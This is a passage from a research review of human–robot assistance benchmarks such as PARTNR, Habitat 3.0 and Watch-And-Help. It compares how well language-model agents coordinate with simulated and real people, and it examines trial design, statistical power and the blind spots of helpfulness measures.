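Another language model, CodeLlama 70B, wrote these programs. Only half were correct at first, but accuracy rose to 92% when the researchers showed the model the corrected program for the task that each new task was adapted from. A typical mistake was to require a cable to be on the bed when the instruction said only to take it to the bedroom. About 90% of the adapted instructions were sound, and both the instruction and the program were right in about 83% of tasks, so roughly one in six of the 100,000 training tasks may be faulty.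 People checked all the validation and test tasks, so this problem doesn't affect the scores below.

### Two agents slower than one

Chang and colleagues mainly tested Llama 3.1 70B. The model reads a description of the house, writes brief reasoning and picks an action, such as exploring the kitchen. Under centralised control, one copy of the model directs both the robot and the simulated human. Under decentralised control, each has its own copy and has to infer what the other is doing. The agents are given the location of every object under full observation, but only the rooms and furniture under partial observation, so they have to find the objects.

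The robot can also use either perfect or learned skills to carry out its actions. Perfect skills use hidden information from the simulator, so the robot can pick up a cup whenever it is close enough. Learned skills are neural networks that control the robot's body from its depth camera and other sensors, and they sometimes fail. The table gives results for the validation tasks.

| Who decides | Objects | Robot's skills | Success | Steps |
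|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules for both | known | perfect | 84% | 1,261 |
| One model for both | known | perfect | 74% | 1,347 |
| A model for each | known | perfect | 74% | 1,916 |
| One agent working alone | known | perfect | 73% | 1,590 |
| One model for both | to be found | perfect | 74% | 2,298 |
| A model for each | to be found | perfect | 73% | 3,295 |
| One agent working alone | to be found | perfect | 73% | 2,519 |
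| A model for each | to be found | learned | 57% | 6,495 |
| A model for each, using camera images | to be found | learned | 30% | 12,491 |

(The hand-written rules had access to the checking program. An appendix gives 25% instead of 30% for the last row.)

With perfect skills, the success rate is almost the same however the agents share the work, but the number of steps differs. When they had to find the objects, two agents with separate models needed 3,295 steps, compared with 2,519 for one agent alone. Calculated from these averages, the speedup is −0.24. Using one model for both agents gave a speedup of 0.10, which is still small. Telling the separate agents where the objects were reduced their steps by 1,379, more than the 997-step reduction from sharing a model.

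Much of the lost time came from agents repeating each other's work, moving objects unrelated to the instruction, and sometimes undoing finished parts of the task. In successful episodes, unnecessary moves made up 21% of all moves when the agents used separate models, 4% when they shared one, and 5% when one agent worked alone. Although the job would have finished sooner without the robot, it did about 60% of the subtasks and would seem very helpful if judged by its share of the work.

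Some failures had causes other than coordination with a partner. Pairs with separate models succeeded in 82% of constraint-free tasks but only 60% of temporal tasks and 66% of heterogeneous ones. Chang and colleagues attribute the 66% to poor reasoning about what each agent can do. But an agent working alone, with no partner's abilities to consider, succeeded in only 68% of the heterogeneous tasks, so most of the difficulty must have another cause, perhaps the additional steps. Temporal tasks were just as hard for a single agent, which succeeded in 58% of them.

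Errors in the agents' information about the house hurt performance the most. When the robot had to recognise objects from camera images, it might mistake shelves for a table or record a living-room table as being in the bedroom. The model relied on these descriptions and rarely recovered from the errors.

Training on successful episodes raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 64% to 70%, nearly matching the much larger Llama 70B, and the smaller model chose its actions 8.6 times as fast. On the test tasks, however, it succeeded in 51% with or without this training, compared with 63% for the larger model.

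All these scores depend on the simulated human as well as the robot, because the language model controlling the simulated human makes its own mistakes and doesn't adapt well to a clumsy partner. Real people succeeded far more often with the same robots, but they too were slower with the robot than alone.

### Newer models

In *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models*, Li, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, on PARTNR. When each agent had its own model and had to find the objects, they report success rates of 73% for GPT-4o and 77% for o3-mini. Both were slower than Llama had been, taking about 5,400 and 5,000 steps respectively. They often tried to pick up objects that were out of reach, but usually corrected this after an error message from the simulator.

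This comparison is rough. Li and colleagues ran each model for ten hours instead of on a fixed set of tasks, so the models didn't all face the same ones. They also define the success rate as the share of correct decisions, but their figures for Llama 3.1 70B match those in the original paper, which uses the ordinary definition. The four-point lead could easily be due to chance.

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, October 2026) gives a better picture of more recent models. It reports results for four models on all 1,000 validation tasks, with a separate copy of the model for each agent and perfect skills. It also corrects the original test's partial-observation setting, which gave the robot everything the simulated human saw, even when she was in another room. In the new version, each agent sees only what is in its own field of view.

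The researchers then added two kinds of information, both available only while the agents are in the same room. An agent can see what its partner is doing, such as walking or picking up an apple, or the two can pool what they know about where objects are. The table gives the success rate and number of steps for each combination.

| Model | Neither | Sees partner | Pools object knowledge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
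| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% / 4,214 | 58.8% / 4,022 | 54.3% / 4,914 | 62.3% / 3,781 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% / 3,056 | 76.2% / 3,425 | 76.9% / 3,041 | 77.5% / 3,095 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4% / 4,118 | 81.2% / 3,193 | 79.9% / 3,081 | 81.1% / 2,911 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3% / 3,857 | 83.6% / 3,112 | 82.2% / 2,951 | 82.4% / 2,794 |

DeepSeek's 83.6% is about ten points above the original result for Llama 70B. Stronger models than these four exist, so current models can probably do better. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the researchers ran each combination only once.

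Unnecessary work fell for every model when it could see its partner, from 38% to 28% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 33% for Gemini. Pooling knowledge helped the stronger models, mainly by keeping them from searching places their partner had already searched. It made the smallest model worse, probably because objects seemed to move by themselves, since the shared information doesn't include who moved them.

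The researchers also asked each model to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. This lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. Szlatincsán and colleagues think the models acted on their predictions instead of on what they saw. If the robot wrongly expects the human to fetch the last plate, it may leave the plate on the table and stop. Asking for predictions also made the instructions longer, which may have contributed to the drop.

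The predictions were also often poor. A model got credit for naming either the partner's next action or the one already under way. When only the next action counted, accuracy on the type of action fell by more than a third, which means much of the earlier accuracy came from recognizing what the partner was already doing.

Even in the better pairs, the human usually had to keep working after the robot had stopped. The robot completed between 52% and 61% of the subtasks in every run. A likely reason for the uneven finish is that only the human can wash or fill things, and somebody often has to carry them to the right place first. Sharing information shortened the time the human spent working alone but hardly changed the division of work.

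### Both agents read the instruction

PARTNR's instructions are much more varied than the goals in Online Watch-And-Help, but the robot doesn't have to infer them, because its prompt contains the full text of the task. The prompt also includes a note that another agent is trying to solve the same task. The simulated human gets the same text. She is labeled the task giver and the robot the task receiver, but these labels matter only when an instruction specifies who should do what, as in "you move it and I'll wash it".

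Chang and colleagues conclude from the slow pairs that the agents could be more efficient if they inferred their partner's intent. As in *Too many cooks*, this means inferring which part of a known job the partner will do next.

An instruction can leave something open, for example by asking for a pair of trousers to go on any chair. The checking program then accepts every chair, so there is no preferred one for the robot to discover. Chang and colleagues treated deeper ambiguity as a defect. They give "Set the table for dinner" as an example of a faulty instruction, because it doesn't say which table, how many places or what cutlery. They found this problem in 5% of a sample of spatial tasks and 2% of heterogeneous ones. Removing such tasks is sensible for a benchmark with a shared instruction, but they would be the most interesting ones for a test of goal inference if the partner had definite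 answers in mind and the robot could ask her or watch what she did.

Neither environment, then, tests goal inference. In the terms of the table-setting example, the robot in both is an oracle helper.

### Hiding the instruction

The obvious way to turn PARTNR into an assistance game is to give the instruction only to the simulated human. The houses, objects and checking programs could stay the same. If the human carried a dirty plate to the sink, the robot could look for other dirty plates and bring them too.

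Her prompt would also have to change. It currently describes the other agent as working on the same task, so she might leave half of the job to a robot that doesn't know about it. The robot would need a new way to decide when to stop, since each agent currently declares itself done when it thinks the instruction is complete.

The new version would have several properties of a good test: the goals vary widely, different goals call for different help, and the checking program scores what the human was asked to achieve. It is less certain that the robot would get enough evidence of the goal in time to help. An average task has 4.7 conditions, so by the time the robot has seen two of them met, there may be little left to do. Those two may also not indicate the rest. Seeing the human put a plate in the sink suggests what to do with the other plates, but not that the human wants the lamp on afterwards.

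The score would also penalise wrong help too little. Moving an unrelated object wastes time but doesn't lower the share of conditions met, unless it undoes something or gets in her way. The score would need to count steps or penalise unnecessary moves. As in Watch-And-Help, a helper that doesn't know the goal could be useful just by finding things. It might be hard to beat, because the original agents spent so much of their time searching.

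The same change wouldn't work for rearrangement in Habitat 3.0. If the robot didn't know the two destinations, it could watch the person deliver one object, but it couldn't infer where the other belongs unless the researchers chose related destinations. If it waited for her to pick up the second object too, it would have nothing left to carry. She would need a way to tell the robot where the second object goes, or the robot would need a way to ask.

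In all three PARTNR studies described here, the agents still share the instruction. Szlatincsán and colleagues let agents exchange facts about objects but not share intentions or ask questions. Of the household tests described earlier, Online Watch-And-Help hides the goal from the helper, and HA-Desire adds a user who has lasting preferences and can answer questions.

A more basic obstacle for PARTNR is that there may be no goal gap to close. In the original experiment with separate models, the robot that knew the instruction made the job take 776 steps longer than it took one agent alone, so a robot that stood still might have done better. DeepSeek's fastest pairs needed 2,794 steps, closer to the 2,519 that Llama needed alone, but the fair comparison would be with DeepSeek working alone. Until a robot that knows the instruction saves its partner time, hiding the instruction would mostly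 test how well the robot avoids slowing its partner down.

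## Trials with real people

Simulated partners can be unrealistically efficient, get stuck, or cope badly with a clumsy robot, and they cannot report whether the help was welcome. Researchers therefore repeat some tests in human-in-the-loop trials, in which a real person controls the partner.

Seven trials with real people cover most of the environments described so far. The helper had to work out the person's goal in only three of the trials.

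### How a trial works

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft trial has most of the features of a good design. Sixteen people each built a different house from the test set five times: first for practice, then once each alone, with AssistanceZero, with the helper trained to imitate a human assistant, and with an expert human player. The participants could see the plan, but the helpers, including the expert, could not.

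People get faster at a house they have built before, so if everyone built alone first, the effect of practice could be mistaken for help. The researchers therefore varied the order with a Latin square, a schedule in which each condition comes first, second, third and last equally often. They also didn't tell participants which helper they were using or whether the three differed, since participants might have favored the researchers' own helper if they had known which it was.

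The main objective measure was the number of blocks a participant placed or broke, divided by the number in their solo run. AssistanceZero reduced it significantly. Participants also rated each helper's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5, and AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitating helper 1.7 and the expert 4.0. The expert's rating is a reasonable target for the AI, because the expert also had to infer the plan.

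A solo baseline is harder to arrange when remembering the task would make a second attempt much easier. In Habitat 3.0, someone who has already moved two objects knows the way the second time, so Puig and colleagues didn't have anyone repeat an episode. Each of their 30 participants did ten episodes alone and ten with each of two robots. A statistical model then estimated the average number of steps in each condition, allowing for differences between people and houses. In Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues had six people do 30 tasks alone, two people per task, and recruited 12 for the trials with a helper. The measured speedup therefore partly reflects differences between the people in the two groups.

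The interface affects how closely the person's situation matches the simulated partner's. Participants in Watch-And-Help clicked on a visible object and chose an action from a menu, with the same view and actions as the planner that usually plays the partner. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) put people inside the simulated care tasks, where the robot's arm could hit them without hurting them. Participants sat in a wheelchair or lay on a hospital bed, wearing a headset and holding two controllers, and the simulated patient's head, waist and arms followed their movements.

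### Seven trials compared

| Environment | Real people | Did the helper know the goal? | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked-AI | 60 | yes | other AI agents | the agent trained with a human model scored highest overall |
| Watch-And-Help | 6 alone, 12 in 90 helped trials | no | people alone | the helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated partner |
| Online Watch-And-Help | 10 in 40 trials | no | people alone | NOPA gave the largest speedup |
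| Assistive VR Gym | 8 in 128 trials | almost certainly | older controllers | the revised controllers succeeded more often |
| Minecraft building game | 16 | no | the same people alone, and a human expert | people needed fewer actions |
| Habitat 3.0 | 30 | yes | the same people alone | people needed 25% and 19% fewer steps with the two robots |
| PARTNR | 129 | yes | people alone and in pairs | people needed 13% and 40% more steps with the two robots |

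The number of participants is a poor guide to how much a trial can show. In the Overcooked-AI trial, Carroll and colleagues assigned each person to one of three agents, so only about 20 people played with each agent. This prevented habits learned with one agent from affecting games with another, but differences between people could be mistaken for differences between agents. Everyone played the five kitchens in the same order, and the trial had no solo baseline.

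The agent trained with a human model did better than the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead over both was statistically significant after the researchers removed 41 games. In some of these, the person had done nothing or the recording was too short. In many others, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over the self-play agent just missed significance ($p = 0.06$). Removing them is reasonable for measuring how well people and agents cooperate, but the researchers decided what to remove after inspecting the games, and a rule fixed in advance would have been more convincing.

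In PARTNR, Chang and colleagues compared people working alone, in pairs, and with robots controlled by either of two Llama models, one large and one small:

| Who did the task | Success | Steps | Second agent's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| A person and the large model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| A person and the small model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

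Two people were faster than one, so a helper can speed up these tasks. The robots slowed people down despite having the instruction. With the small model, the human-robot pair picked up its first object about 300 steps sooner than a person working alone. The pair must have lost time later, when they had to divide the remaining work.

### People who work around the helper

One of the three helpers in the Watch-And-Help trial pursued a random goal. In one episode, it kept trying to put a wine glass in the dishwasher while its partner wanted the glass on the dinner table. The simulated partner kept moving the glass back until time ran out. A real person put everything else on the table first and came back for the glass at the end.

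People therefore succeeded more often with this helper than the simulated partner did. The test probably made their solution easier, because an episode ends as soon as all the goal's conditions are met, so the person only had to put the glass down last. In a real home, the helper could have taken the glass away again before dinner.

In Habitat 3.0, people made up for a different weakness. The robot trained with a single partner had learned to fetch one particular object, so with the simulated test partners it failed far more often than the robot trained with three planners. With real people, both robots succeeded every time. People noticed which object the robot was after and took the other one, or stepped aside to let it pass. The robot trained with a single partner may even have saved them more time, with a relative efficiency of 134% compared with 123%, though the difference was not quite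 significant ($p = 0.053$). It was also the more efficient of the two with the simulated partners, but both efficiencies were much lower there, at 106% and 102%.

A helper can get a good score because the person has learned to help it. In Overcooked-AI's Cramped Room, self-play agents always carried soup to the serving station by the same route, even when someone was standing in the way, so people learned to keep out of their way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that rigid agents gain most from a partner who adapts, which would explain why the agent trained with a human model had a smaller lead with people than in simulation. A trial could measure how much people adapt by counting how often they wait, step aside or change their plans.

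PARTNR's simulated tests missed the effect of how long a helper takes to choose its actions. With a simulated partner, robots using the large and small models needed about the same number of steps. With people, robots using the small model needed 824 fewer steps. Chang and colleagues think this is because the small model chooses actions more quickly, and people keep moving while they wait for a robot.

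### Faults that appeared in virtual reality

The Assistive Gym researchers first trained robots only with simulated people, one male and one female, whose heights were fixed and whose waists never bent. When lab members tried a virtual-reality version, they soon found that the robots sometimes failed to come near them. The researchers then trained revised controllers with simulated people whose torso heights varied over a range of 20 centimetres and whose waist joints started at angles of up to 10 degrees in either direction.

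In simulation, the original and revised controllers did about equally well. The formal trial compared them with eight people, who each did four tasks with both versions on both robots. The table gives success rates:

| Task | PR2: original, simulated people | Original, real people | Revised, real people | Jaco: original, simulated people | Original, real people | Revised, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
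| Feeding | 77% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking | 59% | 75% | 75% | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching | 35% | 25% | 45% | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bathing | 13% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |

(Each figure for real people should cover eight trials, so 45% and 42% can't be simple shares of successes.)

In simulation, the original controllers succeeded in an average of 46% of trials for each robot. With real people, the Jaco failed every drinking, scratching and bathing trial, which the simulated results had given no reason to expect. In one scratching trial, it moved behind the wheelchair. In a bathing trial, the PR2 moved away from the person it was supposed to wash.

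Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the robot had successfully assisted them. Their ratings averaged significantly below the neutral 4 with the original controllers and significantly above it with the revised ones. They felt more comfortable with the revised versions and thought those versions would be safer as real robots. The practice trials may explain some of this improvement, because they always used the revised controllers. Participants could have learned to move in ways that suited those controllers before trying the original ones.

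The trial showed that the simulated bodies were too uniform, but its eight participants were also fairly similar, all able-bodied and aged 19 to 24. Erickson and colleagues note that their controllers assume a cooperative person. Testing with patients who have a tremor or a stiff shoulder might expose faults that this trial could not detect.

### What a null result can show

If helpers do equally well with people and with simulated partners, researchers can run most of their tests in simulation. However, a non-significant difference between results with people and results with simulated partners does not by itself show that the two are equivalent.

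*NOPA* reports that its method's performance with people did not differ significantly from its performance with the planner ($t(9) = 0.87$, $p = 0.40$). The experiment with people ran each of ten episodes once in each of four conditions (alone, with NOPA, with a helper that pursued only the most probable goal, and with a random-goal helper), for a total of 40 trials. The ten pairs in the test therefore seem to be the episodes, each with one result from a person and one from the planner.

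The $t$ statistic is the average difference between the pairs, divided by its standard error. We can recover the size of the difference, in standard deviations of the ten differences, by dividing by the square root of the number of pairs:

$$d = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.87}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.28$$

The approximate 95% confidence interval uses 2.26, the critical value of $t$ for ten pairs:

$$0.28 \pm \frac{2.26}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.28 \pm 0.72$$

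The interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations, so the data are compatible with no difference, a moderate difference in one direction, or a large one in the other. If the standard deviation were 0.5 in units of speedup (an invented figure), the true difference could plausibly be anything from −0.2 to 0.5. A difference of 0.5 would be large even compared with the oracle's speedup of 1.29.

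We can also ask how large a difference the trial was likely to detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference would have to be about

$$\frac{2.26 + 0.88}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 1.0$$

standard deviation, where 0.88 is the value that $t$ falls below 80% of the time. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, a trial with ten pairs would miss it more than two times out of three. It would take about 34 pairs to have an 80% chance of finding it.

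To show that people and simulated partners are equivalent, researchers would need to decide beforehand on the largest difference that would not matter. The usual test is then whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that limit. With ten pairs, the interval extends 0.58 standard deviations on either side of the average difference. If the limit were half a standard deviation, the trial could not have passed even with an average difference of zero.

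The Watch-And-Help trial was larger, with 30 pairs for each helper. The difference for the random-goal helper was significant, $t(29) = 2.36$, or 0.43 standard deviations. The same average difference in ten pairs would have given a $p$ of about 0.2, so a trial the size of the online one would probably not have detected how people worked around that helper.

For the planner with an inferred goal, the Watch-And-Help result was $t(29) = 1.78$, $p = 0.1$. Puig and colleagues conclude that working with their simulated partner is generally comparable to working with people. But the estimated difference is 0.32 standard deviations, slightly larger than in the online trial, and the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.7. In both studies, the helpers ranked in the same order with people as with the simulated partner, which is better evidence for using it. A researcher who only wants to know which of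 two helpers is better can tolerate some error in how much each one helps.

In Assistive VR Gym, the participants' torso heights differed significantly from those in the original simulation but not from those in the revised one ($p = 0.29$). The revised simulation is probably a better match because it includes a range of heights, but a non-significant result with eight people can't show that it is a good match.

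### Good scores for a helper that misread the goal

Suppose that someone wants a plate, a fork and a wine glass on the table, which would take her 36 steps alone. The helper thinks she wants a water glass. It brings the plate, the fork and a water glass while she fetches the wine glass and puts the water glass back, and they finish in 24 steps. (These numbers are invented.)

The speedup is $36/24 - 1 = 0.5$, and the helper did two thirds of the useful work, although it was wrong about the only item in doubt. Alone, she would need six actions to pick up and put down three objects. With the helper, she needs four. If the score ignored extra objects, she could leave the water glass on the table and need only two, so the helper would appear to save more actions if she didn't correct its mistake.

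Each measure has its own blind spot:

| Measure | How it can be high when the helper has misread the goal |
|---|---|
| Speedup | most of the work is the same for every likely goal, or the helper reveals useful objects by opening cupboards |
| Actions saved | the helper corrects its own mistakes while the person waits, or the person leaves them uncorrected |
| Helper's share of the work | the helper does some of the right jobs but gets in the way of the others |
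| Rated understanding | the helper's guess is wrong but happens to produce sensible help |
| Rated helpfulness | the useful part of the help outweighs the mistake |
| Rated trust | the mistake hasn't mattered yet |

Speedup at least counts the time that mistakes cost, so a helper that is badly wrong will usually get a low or negative one. The helper's share of the work is much less reliable, even when the helper knows the goal. In Habitat 3.0, the robot trained with three planners moved 44% of the objects and the other robot 36%, yet people seemed to finish sooner with the one that did less. In PARTNR, the small model took over about a quarter of the work and still made the task longer. The share also depends heavily on the partner, since PARTNR's robots did about 60% of the subtasks when a language model played the person. (Overcooked-AI's constructive interdependence is more informative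 than a simple share, because it counts how often one cook uses what the other has done.)

Ratings can capture what a step count misses, such as whether the help was annoying. After each trial in Watch-And-Help, participants rated how much the helper knew about their goal, how helpful it was and whether they would trust it to do its job, on scales from 1 to 7. The helpfulness scale ran from "hurting" through "neutral" to "very helpful", so people could report that a helper had made things worse. Their ratings agreed with the objective scores. But the GOMA study showed that people can judge a helper's understanding only from what it does.

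Counting mistakes directly would help, such as the objects people put back or the blocks they break after the helper has placed them. A comparison with a goal-blind helper would show how much of the benefit came from the easy parts of the task, but none of the seven trials paired people with one. The three trials that hid the goal didn't pair people with an oracle helper either, so we can't calculate how much of the goal gap any helper has closed with real people.

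### Someone else's goal

In all these trials, the researchers chose the goal. They showed Watch-And-Help's participants which objects had to go where and told them to finish as fast as possible. In the Minecraft game, people copied houses that strangers had designed. An assigned goal makes the score exact and lets researchers repeat a task under several conditions, but it replaces the person's own wishes with a list of instructions.

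People usually care about more than where objects end up. Someone cooking for friends may enjoy the cooking and want help only with the dishes. Someone furnishing a room may change her mind when she sees the sofa in place. An assigned list of objects and places doesn't account for either wish, so a helper could ignore both and still get a perfect score. Someone who is tired and in no hurry might welcome even PARTNR's slow robots, but the trials couldn't test this because participants were controlling a character with a keyboard, not doing their own chores.

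The Overcooked-AI players who got in the agent's way apparently wanted to find out what it would do. They were failing by the game's score, and the researchers removed their games. The free play in the Hidden-Utility Self-Play trial, by contrast, let people act on preferences that the score didn't measure.

A trial could combine the two approaches. In the Minecraft game, each participant could design a house, and the researchers could record the plan before the helper saw anything. The participant would then build the house with different helpers, free to change the plan while building, and decide at the end which version they preferred. The score would be less exact because the goal could change between attempts, but a helper that noticed the change would now get credit for it.

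It is harder to give participants a personal stake in trials of physical care. In Assistive VR Gym, the itch was a blue marker on a simulated arm, so participants felt no relief when the robot scratched it.
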